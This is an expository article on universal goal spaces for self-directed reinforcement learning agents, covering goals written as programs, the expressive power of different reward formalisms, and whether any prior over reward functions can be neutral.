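# Universal goal spaces: goals as programs and arbitrary reward functions

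## What it means for a goal space to be universal

An autotelic agent is an artificial agent that sets its own goals and learns to reach them. The word comes from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end). Most learning machines are given a goal by someone else, such as winning at chess or steering a balloon. Researchers model autotelic agents on children, who constantly invent problems for themselves and gain skills nobody planned for them.

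An agent that invents its own goals draws them from a *goal space*, the set of goals that its goal-setting process can represent. In most systems to date, an engineer has defined this set. A *universal* goal space contains every goal that a computer program could score, given the data the program is allowed to read. Whether such a space frees the agent from its designer is an open question, because the designer no longer decides which goals are possible, but somebody or something still determines how often each one comes up.

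### Goals as scoring rules

Autotelic agents mostly learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A *reward function* is the rule that assigns this number to a state of the world, or to a whole history of states and actions, based on how well the agent is meeting a goal.

In the standard formulation of reinforcement learning, the problem includes a reward function, along with the possible states, the possible actions and the rules by which one state follows another. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), the survey that proposed the word "autotelic" for this family of agents, removes the reward function from the problem, so the agent has to supply its own. A goal becomes a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*), where *z* is a compact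 label that the agent's behaviour can depend on and *R* is a reward function that measures progress.

Such an agent observes the current state, samples a goal, acts with the goal's label as an extra input, and records what happened. Later it uses *R* to compute rewards for the recorded attempt and adjusts its behaviour. Because the agent can compute *R* itself, it can also rescore an old attempt under a different goal. For example, if a throw misses the bin and hits the wall, the agent can learn from it both as a failed attempt to hit the bin and as a successful attempt to hit the wall.

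The designer's influence depends most on the step where the agent "draws a goal". The process that draws the goal is the *sampler*. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) places it inside the agent, next to the reward function. A sampler can be as simple as a die roll, or it can be a search procedure or a language model that writes goals in English. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen copies of an AI coding assistant on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with a body and some memory files but no task or list of goals to pick from. One copy arranged ten blocks like bowling pins and rolled a rock at them. Another built a ring of eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground.

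Some researchers doubt that a reward function captures what a goal is. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, call reducing goals to reward functions parsimonious but insufficient, both for people who specify goals to machines and for agents that propose their own tasks. Psychologists also include commitment in the definition of a goal, and an agent can store a scoring rule without being committed to anything. Still, treating goals as scoring rules gives "every goal" a precise meaning, namely every scoring rule of some stated kind, so one can ask what belongs to the set.

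### A robot, ten spots, a ball and a bin

A robot is in a room with ten numbered spots on the floor, a rug, a ball and a bin. Its designer first allows ten goals, "be at spot 1" through "be at spot 10". Goal *k* has the label *k* and a reward function that returns 1 while the robot stands on spot *k* and 0 otherwise. The sampler picks one of the ten goals uniformly at random. The robot chooses its own goals, in a sense, but it will never set out to throw the ball into the bin.

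This is close to how people built such systems when Colas and colleagues surveyed the field. In most approaches, an engineer fixed the goal space in advance, typically as target positions in a maze or for blocks. Of the 27 autotelic systems in their table, twelve use ready-made goal labels and reward functions, nine learn the labels but keep a ready-made reward function, and six learn both.

A goal space can be very large without being universal. One system in the survey states goals as logical formulas over facts such as being near, on or holding something. Suppose there are four yes-or-no facts: the robot is on the rug, it is near the bin, it holds the ball, and the ball is in the bin. These give at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A goal is any choice of which combinations count as success, so there are up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 goals. But each goal concerns a single moment, so none can require something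 to happen twice.

So the designer goes further and admits any program over positions and contacts. A *goal program* is a goal written as code that reads what the agent did and returns a score. The space now contains "land the ball in the bin twice without leaving the rug", which might look like this:

```
landings = 0
for each moment in the record:
    if the robot's position is off the rug: return 0
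    if the ball touches the bottom of the bin, and did not a moment ago:
        landings = landings + 1
return 1 if landings is 2 or more, otherwise 0
```

The program needs the whole record because the current state can leave out what happened earlier. The ball in the bin looks the same after the second landing as after the first, and a robot on the rug looks the same whether or not it stepped off a minute ago. Colas and colleagues call such goals time-extended, and they note that the approaches they reviewed judged success from single states, sometimes with a little history included in the state.

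A goal program may not match the English sentence it is meant to express. The example program counts one throw that bounces inside the bin as two landings. A universal space also contains a great many goals that nobody could achieve. With only one ball, the example goal is achievable only if the bin is close enough for the robot to retrieve the ball without stepping off the rug.

The room is loosely based on a real experiment. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, then translated 98 of the games into programs by hand. Their 2024 preprint, which has the same title, describes how the programs run. An interpreter turns each one into a state machine, steps through a recording of states and actions, tracks progress on each part of the game, and emits a reward according to the scoring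 rule. The researchers required every game to have a score, arguing that any goal can be scored by rewarding its achievement. They dropped eight games that were too unclear or too complicated to translate, so the programs cover most of the games but not all.

### What a goal program can refer to

A goal space is universal only relative to its *goal interface*, the observations and built-in operations that a goal program may refer to. If *o*(*h*) is the interface's output for a history *h*, every goal program computes some function of *o*(*h*). Two histories with the same output therefore get the same score from every program, however long or ingenious it is. For example, the designer gave the robot only positions and contacts, so its goal programs cannot refer to colour, and it cannot aim to finish quietly unless someone gives it a microphone.

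Working systems have very different interfaces. In the island environment of Cloos and colleagues, an observation is text listing every object's name, position, dimensions, orientation, shape and colour, and the agent acts through six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. In *SIMA 2* (2025), a Google DeepMind project on agents for virtual worlds, the scorer is Google's Gemini model, which receives video and a goal in words but has no access to the game's internal variables. It is therefore much easier to refer to an exact height in the first system than in the second.

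Suppose the robot's language has no built-in operation for "inside the bin". If the language is general-purpose, a programmer can define the operation from positions. The space can still express the same goals, but the programs get longer, which matters to any sampler that favours short programs. In a restricted language, a missing operation can make a goal impossible to express. Davidson and colleagues designed their language to express their participants' games, with relations such as "in" and "on" and time words such as "once" and "then". They expect that other domains would require changes to it, and they find it unclear how anyone would write "I want to do well in school" as a program.

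*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), a paper on language-model agents that set their own tasks, similarly concedes that "there is no absolute open-endedness". It describes the realistic target as an agent whose behaviour appears unbounded even though its implementation limits it.

### Leaving a goal out, and making it improbable

A designer can keep the robot from playing basketball either by leaving basketball out, as the list of ten spots does, or by including it with a tiny probability. The *support* is the set of goals with a probability above zero of being drawn. The *prior* is each goal's probability before the agent has learned anything.

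The two can be far apart. Suppose the sampler writes goal programs by picking symbols uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 20, and that "be at spot 3" takes 3 symbols while the two-landings goal takes 12. The sampler produces the first about once in 20³ = 8,000 draws, and that way of writing the second about once in 20¹², or roughly four thousand trillion. At one draw per second, the robot would wait on average a little over two hours for the first goal and about 130 million years for the second, even though the second is also in the support.

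For a robot with a working life of ten years, that looks no different from a ban, but the two differ if the sampler learns. Suppose it multiplies each goal's probability by a weight, higher for goals the robot has learned something from, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A small probability can grow under this rule, but a zero probability stays zero. Growth isn't guaranteed, since the robot learns nothing directly about a goal it never draws. It needs some way to transfer credit from goals it has tried, such as landing the ball once, to untried goals built from the same parts. Samplers that shift their probabilities are common. Colas and colleagues review some that favour goals of intermediate difficulty, others that favour rarely visited regions of the goal space, and others that favour goals on which the agent's competence is changing fastest.

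Zero-shot reinforcement learning involves the same two choices. It trains an agent without a set task so that the agent can act well on a new reward function as soon as it receives one. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses separate symbols for the set of reward functions under consideration, which may include all possible rewards or only some, and the distribution from which the test rewards come, which is unknown during training.

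*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) lists several priors that a researcher might adopt when she knows nothing about future tasks. In the robot's room, if reward depends only on which of the ten spots the robot occupies, a reward function is a list of ten numbers. Under the white-noise prior, each number is independent of the others. Under the Dirichlet prior, spots that the robot passes between directly tend to have similar numbers. Both priors have complete support, meaning they give some probability to the neighbourhood of every possible list. But white noise mostly produces jumbled lists, while the Dirichlet prior favours smooth ones, such as rewards that rise steadily towards one wall. A third prior, random goal-reaching, puts a reward on one spot picked at random and nothing anywhere else. This is the designer's original ten-sided die, so its support contains only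 ten reward functions.

"All reward functions" in this literature usually means all functions of the current state. A goal space that contains all of these can still lack the goal of landing twice, unless the state includes a count of landings.

### Two answers

One answer to the question about the designer is that a universal space removes the limit, because it excludes no goals. This answer grows out of a long-standing ambition to build systems that can generate any task. Schmidhuber's *POWERPLAY* (2011) described a search for new tasks that could range over all computable task descriptions. Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) introduced the term "Darwin Complete" for an encoding that can create any possible learning environment. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write tasks as code so as to reach, in principle, anything a computer can simulate. On this view, a designer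 who admits every program doesn't have to think of basketball before the robot can play it, as the designer of the ten spots did, and a lopsided starting point matters less because experience can correct it.

The other answer is that the limit moves into the prior. It draws on work in zero-shot reinforcement learning, where researchers must pick a distribution of training rewards before they know what anyone will ask of the agent. Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), who train agents on random reward functions, call the prior "a design choice" in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*. Ollivier shows that a method can have an unstated prior. The successor-feature approach, which approximates each reward by a weighted sum of features of the state, is optimal on average if rewards are white noise. This work is about training and makes no claim about an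 agent's autonomy, but the second answer extends its point to agents that set their own goals. On this view, a designer who admits every program and then picks the sampler has largely settled which goals the robot will ever try, though less visibly than the designer who lists them.

Theorems establish what a space of programs or reward functions contains and whether any prior over it can be neutral. Experiments and working systems show what agents do under particular priors, and studies of people and language models show which goals they invent on their own. Whether choosing the prior amounts to choosing the goals is partly a philosophical question, and the arguments about it depend on what counts as a constraint.

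## Theorems on what reward functions and programs can express

Replacing the list of ten spots with arbitrary programs gives the robot a larger goal space, and theorems show what the change adds. The table below orders goal languages by expressive power, meaning the set of goals each can express. Each language can express all the goals of the languages above it and at least one more.

| Goal language | A goal that it adds | Why the language above cannot state it |
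|---|---|---|
| One target state | Be at spot 3 | |
| Weighted sums of features | Be on the rug, and preferably have the ball in the bin too | A target state is all or nothing |
| Logical conditions on the current state, with points for each | Be on the rug or have the ball in the bin, but not both | Points that simply add up cannot reward one without the other |
| Temporal logic and finite automata | Land the ball twice without leaving the rug | The current state does not show what happened earlier |
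| Programs in a Turing-complete language | Land the ball a prime number of times | A fixed amount of memory cannot hold an unlimited count |
| All functions whatever | Land the ball *n* times, where the *n*th program in some fixed list eventually stops | No program can work out the score |

A feature is a number that depends on the state, such as 1 if the robot is on the rug and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reward adds *a* points when the robot is on the rug and *b* points when the ball is in the bin. The designer wants the ball alone to score higher than neither, so *b* must be positive. She also wants the rug alone to score higher than both together, so *b* must be negative, and no choice of weights satisfies both preferences.

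A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them as events occur, and a *reward machine* is a finite automaton that outputs rewards as it moves. The two-landings goal needs four states: no landings yet, one landing, finished and failed. Temporal logic states similar goals as formulas, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". On finite records, automata can express slightly more than standard linear temporal logic, which cannot express the goal of an even number of landings.

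A programming language is Turing-complete if it can express any calculation that a computer could do with enough time and memory. Reward machines are not Turing-complete because they cannot keep an unlimited count, such as the number of visits to a state (*Reward Machines*, 2020). Researchers have since added memory in stages. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a pile of symbols of which the machine can read only the top one. In its example, an agent must enter a maze, find a treasure and leave by retracing its path. The machine adds a symbol to the stack for each move on the way in, then checks each move on the way out against the top symbol.

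Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, attach counters to the machine instead. In their example, the agent must observe the letter A *N* times, then B, then C *N* times, where *N* varies at random between episodes. One counter is enough for this goal. With two counters, the machine can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so it can express any goal that a program can.

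The extra memory makes learning harder because the agent has to consider its contents when choosing an action. In a maze with four directions, paths of up to twenty moves can produce about 1.5 trillion different stacks. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also let the agent see only the top few symbols. In the maze, the top symbol determines the right way back, so the agent has to distinguish only five cases, the four directions and an empty stack.

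Bester and colleagues cap the length of an episode, which also caps the counters. If observations take finitely many values, there are then only finitely many possible records, and a large enough finite automaton could score any goal about them. In this setting, programs can describe some goals more briefly than automata can, but they can't express any additional goals.

### Complete for which class

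A goal language is *expressively complete* for a class of goals if it can express every goal in the class, so any claim of completeness has to specify the class. Logical formulas over the robot's four yes-or-no facts are complete for yes-or-no goals about a single moment. A Turing-complete language is complete for computable scoring rules over the data its programs can read.

No programming language can express every scoring rule. A program is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so one can list all programs, starting with the shortest. If observations and actions take finitely many values, one can list all finite records of the robot's behaviour in the same way. Let *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, … be the records, and let *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃, … be the yes-or-no scoring rules that programs compute. Define a rule *d* that gives each record *h*ₙ the opposite of the score that *f*ₙ gives it. Rule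 *d* disagrees with each *f*ₙ about *h*ₙ, so no program computes it.

This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. It applies to any list of scoring rules, so there are strictly more rules than programs. The computable reward functions are therefore a much smaller set than all reward functions. This difference exists only when the domain is infinite. If reward depends just on which of ten spots the robot occupies, there are 1,024 yes-or-no goals, and each has a short program.

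Representing goals as programs excludes only goals that no algorithm can score. An autotelic agent has to compute its own rewards, so it could not use those goals. The class of all computable scoring rules is therefore about as large as a designer of such agents could want.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A scoring rule also has to favour the right behaviour. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow a distinction from linguistics, treating the numbers in a reward function as its syntax and the ranking it gives to *policies* (rules for choosing actions) as its meaning. Different numbers can have the same meaning. If a runner training for a marathon gets a bonus for improving on yesterday's time and an equal penalty for falling back, the best way to pursue the marathon stays the same. With the bonus alone, she does best by repeatedly falling back and improving.

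Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends on the latest state and action and on nothing earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such a reward can convey. They imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent who will maximise whatever reward she writes. Bob ranks a policy by its *value*, the total reward that it collects on average from the starting state, with later rewards discounted by a fixed factor per step. Alice can define her task in three ways:

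- as a set of acceptable policies, which must all have higher value than the rest;
- as a partial ordering of policies, from better to worse;
- as a partial ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

They proved that for each of the three there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward function expresses.

The smallest case has two states and two actions. Suppose a lamp in the robot's room switches between on and off at every step, whatever the robot does, and the robot has two buttons. The task is to press one button when the lamp is on and the other when it is off, and it doesn't matter which is which. Let policy 12 press button 1 when the lamp is on and button 2 when it is off, let V₁₂ be its value, and name the other three policies and their values in the same way. The acceptable policies are 12 and 21.

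The buttons don't affect the lamp, so every policy spends the same discounted amount of time with the lamp on, say *m*, and with the lamp off, say *n*. If *r* is the reward for a button press, the values are:

V₁₂ = *m* · *r*(on, 1) + *n* · *r*(off, 2)
V₂₁ = *m* · *r*(on, 2) + *n* · *r*(off, 1)
V₁₁ = *m* · *r*(on, 1) + *n* · *r*(off, 1)
V₂₂ = *m* · *r*(on, 2) + *n* · *r*(off, 2)

The top two lines contain the same four terms as the bottom two, so V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. The weights for the rug and the ball failed for the same reason.

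Abel and colleagues also show that no choice of transitions between the two states or of discount factor lets a reward function express the task. Changing the action in one state at a time can turn any policy into an optimal one without ever losing value. Policies 12 and 21 differ in both states, so changing one into the other this way passes through 11 or 22, and if 12 and 21 are both optimal, that intermediate policy must be optimal too.

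A program that reads the history expresses the task at once:

```
for each moment in the record:
    last[lamp] = button pressed
    if last[on] and last[off] both exist and differ: reward 1
    otherwise: reward 0
```

With a discount factor of 0.9, policies 12 and 21 receive a reward of 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, so their value is 9. Policies 11 and 22 receive no reward. The program stores only two button presses, so a reward machine would work equally well. The task needs some memory, but far less than a Turing-complete language provides.

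Several Markov rewards used together can also solve this problem without memory. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, accepts any policy whose value on each reward is above a stated minimum. For the lamp, one reward adds 1 for each press of button 2 and another subtracts 1. With minimums of 2 and −8, the discounted count of button-2 presses must be between 2 and 8. Policies 12 and 21 are accepted, with counts of about 4.7 and 5.3, and policies 11 and 22 are rejected, with counts of 0 and 10. The method handles any set of acceptable deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy visits states and actions exactly as often as an unacceptable one.

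Alice can find out whether her task has a Markov reward. As the four equations show, a policy's value is a weighted sum of the unknown reward numbers, so her task can be written as a list of linear inequalities. Abel and colleagues solve these by linear programming, and their algorithm returns a suitable reward function or correctly reports that none exists. Its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare them with policies that differ from one of them in a single state. If rewards can take only finitely many values, rather than any number, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

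They also ran the test on random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, drawing 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward, and fewer tasks had one when the acceptable policies were less alike. They warn that such trends may not hold in other environments. A task can also have a Markov reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them.

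### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received as reward. The lamp seems to be a counterexample only if rewards ignore the past. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

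They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, and they start from four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down for rational preference:

- Completeness: for any two distributions, the preference ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
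- Independence: a preference for A over B survives mixing both with the same C in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A preference satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function *u* on histories whose expected value gives the same ranking. The reward for a step can then be *u* of the history after the step minus *u* of the history before it. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, and the rewards add up to the utility of the final history. So a reward that depends on history can always express such a preference, though computing it may require remembering the entire past, which Bowling and colleagues point out an agent with limited resources may not be able to do.

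A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. If the same step is added before two possible continuations, the preference between them may weaken or keep its strength, but it cannot reverse. Their theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward expresses it, with a discount that may vary from step to step. The lamp task breaks the fifth axiom because button 2 is the better continuation after button 1 with the lamp on, but the worse one after button 2.

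Goals that break one of the first four axioms are a bigger problem for a universal goal space, because no scoring rule for histories can express them, whatever program computes it. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of wanting an outcome to have at least some threshold probability and being indifferent to any higher probability. Suppose the robot wants its throw to go in at least half the time and doesn't care about doing better. If a hit scores *s* and a miss scores *f*, a policy that hits with probability *p* has expected score *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. This is a straight line in *p*, but the goal needs a jump at one half. A program can score "at least fifty of the next hundred throws", but that goal is about the record of throws, not the probability of a hit.

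Incomparable values are another exception. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the reward hypothesis limits us to goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. Someone who thinks that justice and mercy have no common scale, for example, denies completeness. One can reply that a goal that leaves some outcomes unranked gives an agent too little to act on. The axioms can't settle this dispute because it is about which preferences count as goals.

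Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives by the policy rankings each can produce. By this measure, the order in the table does not hold. Over infinite trajectories, a temporal logic formula can require that the robot never leave the rug, and then even a tiny chance of slipping at each step lowers a policy's value from 1 to 0. A reward machine with discounting cannot reproduce such jumps, because a tiny change in the policy changes its value only slightly. But each trajectory either satisfies a temporal logic formula or does not, so in a deterministic environment a formula cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies. An arbitrary function that scores whole trajectories can produce both kinds of ranking. The comparison is limited to policies that depend only on the current state, and some of its results do not hold for policies with memory.

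### Goals that an agent could learn

A language may be able to state a goal that no agent could learn to reach. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that learning is possible if the objective, a function that scores an infinite path of states and actions, is computable. This means that a machine reading the path can produce ever closer approximations to the score. Because the machine has read only a finite part of the path at any moment, the beginning of the path must nearly determine the score. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps changes the total by at most 0.01.

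The agent can therefore treat the goal as a task of finite length, for which learning algorithms already exist. The theorem is that every computable objective is *PAC-learnable* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). This means that an algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of computing steps that depends only on the required accuracy and confidence and the numbers of states and actions.

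The number can be enormous, since Yang and colleagues deliberately set no limit on how fast it grows. Their construction treats each possible history as a separate state. With ten spots and four actions there are about 10¹⁰⁵ histories of 66 steps, so the theorem is no help in training a real robot. It does establish that every computable goal is learnable in principle in a finite environment.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though goals that fail it can be impossible to learn. "Never leave the rug", with no time limit, is not computable in this sense, because an agent that has stayed on the rug for any length of time could still step off it later. A 2022 paper by the same researchers had already proved that infinite-horizon objectives in linear temporal logic are not PAC-learnable.

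### What the interface leaves out

All these results take the data as given. Yang and colleagues make this explicit by separating an objective from its *labelling function*, which translates the states and actions of a particular environment into the features that the objective uses. The labelling function serves as the goal interface, and a more powerful language for writing objectives does not add to the features it supplies.

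Counting reward automata are Turing-complete, but they read only true-or-false observations. Suppose the goal is to throw a ball farther than last time, and the only signals are "the ball is moving" and "the ball has stopped". A program can count throws, compare their durations and test whether the number of throws is prime, but it cannot measure how far the ball went. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) offers an alternative that also accepts numbers and text.

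Rewards predicted from camera images have the same problem. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a model that makes such predictions and notes that the model can assign the same reward to identical images even when a hidden part of the scene matters to the task. For example, a ball behind the bin looks the same as no ball. Memory can help, but only if the recorded observations contain evidence of the missing fact, such as an earlier frame showing the ball rolling out of sight.

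A designer who observes the environment directly can sometimes get around the limit. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to the case where the designer holds the preferences, observes more than the agent and sends it a reward. An agent that writes its own goal programs doesn't get this help unless someone adds the designer's observations to its interface.

### Programs that nobody can check

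Universality creates another problem, which better sensors would not solve. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will finish. If such a checker existed, one could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "finishes", and stops if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about this program either way. Henry Rice later extended the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs share or that none has.

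This means that no procedure can decide, for every goal program, whether the goal is achievable. Given any program P, we can write the goal "run P, and when it finishes, return 1 if the robot is at spot 3". The robot can reach this goal exactly when P finishes, so a procedure that recognised achievable goals would solve Turing's problem. A search that tries more and more records, running the goal program for longer and longer, will eventually find one that satisfies it, if one exists. If none exists, the search runs forever, so it can never show that a goal is unsatisfiable.

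The designer might allow only programs that are certain to finish, for instance by banning open-ended loops. If a computer can recognise which programs qualify, the diagonal argument applies again. A computer can list the permitted programs, run the *n*th on the *n*th record, and return the opposite score. This procedure always finishes, so it is a usable goal, but the language doesn't contain it. Any such language therefore leaves out some computable scoring rules.

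In practice, designers stop any program that runs too long, as samplers that draw random programs have to do. Under a fixed limit of a million steps, a program that reads the record from the beginning can read at most the first million entries. A finite automaton, perhaps a very large one, could compute the same score, so the goal space shrinks from the fifth row of the table to the fourth. A limit that grows with the length of the record allows more goals. But for any computable limit, the diagonal argument still produces a goal that a slower program could score but no program within the limit can.

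## Theorems on whether a distribution over reward functions can be neutral

A sampler has to draw from the goal space, however large it is, and a designer who wants no influence over the outcome might leave the draw to chance. In the robot's room, she could toss a coin for each of the ten spots. The reward per step is 1 on spots that came up heads and 0 on the others. Each of the 1,024 reward functions that assign 0 or 1 to each spot is then equally likely.

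### Rewards decided by coin flips

Suppose that the robot has to choose its policy before it learns how the coins fell. Let *P*ₜ(*s*) be the probability that it is on spot *s* at step *t*, and let γ be the discount factor. The expected return, meaning the average total of discounted reward, is:

Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ *P*ₜ(*s*) · ½ = Σₜ γᵗ · ½ = 1/(2(1 − γ))

The robot is always somewhere, so the probabilities of its possible positions add up to 1 at each step and drop out of the sum. With a discount factor of 0.9, every policy has an expected return of 5, whether the robot circles the room, stands still or wanders. The coins don't have to be fair or independent. If every spot has the same average reward μ, every policy chosen without knowing the rewards has an expected return of μ/(1 − γ).

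The tie ends once the robot can see its rewards. Suppose it can get from any spot to any other in one step. Its expected return is about 9.1 if it stays wherever it finds a reward and otherwise tries a new spot, and about 9.5 if it knows all ten rewards in advance.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a related result for search algorithms that inspect points one at a time and use the values found so far to choose the next point. Averaged over all possible functions, any two such algorithms perform equally well, so hill climbing does no better at finding a maximum than hill descending or picking points at random. In the robot's room, any three results from three different spots are consistent with exactly 2⁷ = 128 of the 1,024 reward functions, so they carry no information about the other seven spots. The theorem counts only inspections of new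 points, so it does not apply to the advantage the robot gains by staying where it finds a reward and collecting it again.

These theorems give one precise meaning of "neutral", namely that no search method has an advantage. Many priors are neutral in this sense. Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if all functions in a set are equally likely, no search method has an advantage exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that moving the values around among the points always gives another function in the set. The set of all 1,024 reward functions is closed under permutation. The designer's original list of ten goals is too, since moving the single reward to another spot gives another goal on the list.

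*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) explains that when functions are not equally likely, the condition for neutrality is that the prior be *block uniform*: functions with the same values in a different arrangement must have the same probability. In the robot's room, this makes all goals with the same number of rewarded spots equally likely, but the designer can still choose how likely each number from zero to ten is. Priors that are equally neutral towards search methods can therefore produce very different goals. If all 1,024 functions are equally likely, about 1% of goals reward exactly one spot. That share rises to 9% if all eleven numbers of rewarded spots are equally likely, and to 100% under the ten-sided die.

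A designer might also not want this kind of neutrality. Almost all functions in a large space are noise. With 100 spots instead of ten, fewer than one in a million yes-or-no reward functions have a description shorter than 80 bits, because there are too few short descriptions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that such incompressible objects are extremely uncommon in practice and that real learning problems share much structure, so a learner that favours simple answers can do well on most of them. Igel and Toussaint likewise conclude that the classes of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation. This is a good reason to abandon coin flips, but replacing them requires a judgement about which goals are realistic. Priors that favour short programs, for instance, are not block uniform.

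### Planning for the worst case

The designer could drop probabilities and judge a policy by its worst result, usually measured by *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the policy's return. Suppose a reward function gives 1 on some spots and 0 on the rest, and its opposite swaps the two values. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible return is 10 for whichever function gives 1 on the robot's starting spot and 9 for the other. If a policy is chosen without knowing which of the two applies, its returns on them add up to 10, so its two regrets add up to 9 and at least one is 4.5 or more. The largest possible regret is 9.

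*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a general version of this for agents that see a reward signal that may have been corrupted in any way. The worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof also pairs each reward function with its opposite, since both could lie behind the same observed signal. Worst-case planning separates policies more sharply only if the designer guards against fewer reward functions, which means choosing a support.

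### An agent that cannot store every reward function

An autotelic agent is not blind in this way, because it can read its own goals. Its difficulty is that it has limited memory and practice time. Zero-shot reinforcement learning deals with the same difficulty. The agent turns each reward function *r* that it receives into a short code *z* = Φ(*r*), usually a list of numbers, which selects one of the policies that it learned in training. Ollivier shows how to train for the quantity that researchers measure at the end:

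average return = E over *r* ~ β of *V*(*r*, π_Φ(*r*))

Here β is the prior over reward functions, and *V*(*r*, π) is the return of policy π on reward *r*, averaged over starting states. With unlimited capacity, the agent could in theory work out the best policy for every reward function in advance, and the prior would not matter. With a short code, many reward functions have to share a policy, and the prior affects which ones share and what the shared policy does.

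Ollivier proves that the best policy for a code is the optimal policy for the mean of all the reward functions with that code, weighted by the prior. This holds because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return over several reward functions equals its return on their average. Suppose that "be at spot 3" and "be at spot 7" share a code, and that the prior gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. The mean reward is then 0.6 on spot 3 and 0.4 on spot 7. The robot should go to spot 3 and stay there rather than divide its time between the two spots, even though it then fails completely whenever the goal is spot 7. If the prior slightly favoured spot 7 instead, the robot should always go there, so a small change in the prior can reverse the behaviour.

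Ollivier also considers a version that penalises variation in performance between tasks. Under white-noise rewards, this penalty encourages policies to spread their time over more of the state space. A designer can therefore use it to make policies hedge, but choosing between the average and a more cautious measure is another decision she has to make.

### Four uninformative priors

Ollivier calls the white-noise, Dirichlet, goal-reaching and scattered priors uninformative. The formulas for these priors use a dataset of movements recorded without rewards. Let ρ(*s*) be the share of recorded states that are *s*, E the average over the recorded data, and *s*′ the state recorded immediately after *s*.

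| Prior | How it generates a reward function |
|---|---|
| White noise | Probability proportional to exp(−½ E[*r*(*s*)²]) |
| Dirichlet | Probability proportional to exp(−½ (E[(*r*(*s*) − *r*(*s*′))²] + α E[*r*(*s*)²])), with α > 0 |
| Random goal-reaching | Draw a state *s*\* from the data, set *r*(*s*\*) = 1/ρ(*s*\*), and set *r* to 0 elsewhere |
| Scattered | Draw a number *k*, then *k* states from the data with random weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ. Each drawn state *s*ᵢ adds *cₖ* · *w*ᵢ/ρ(*s*ᵢ) to the reward there, and *r* is 0 elsewhere |

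The Dirichlet formula penalises differences in reward between consecutive states, and it includes the α term because a constant reward would otherwise carry no penalty. Dividing by ρ(*s*\*) keeps the average reward over the data equal to 1, which matters in continuous spaces, where the robot would otherwise almost never hit the exact target and the goal would be worth nothing. The scattered prior connects two of the other priors, since it is random goal-reaching when there is one state with a fixed weight, and it approaches white noise as *k* grows when the weights are normally distributed and *cₖ* = 1/√*k*.

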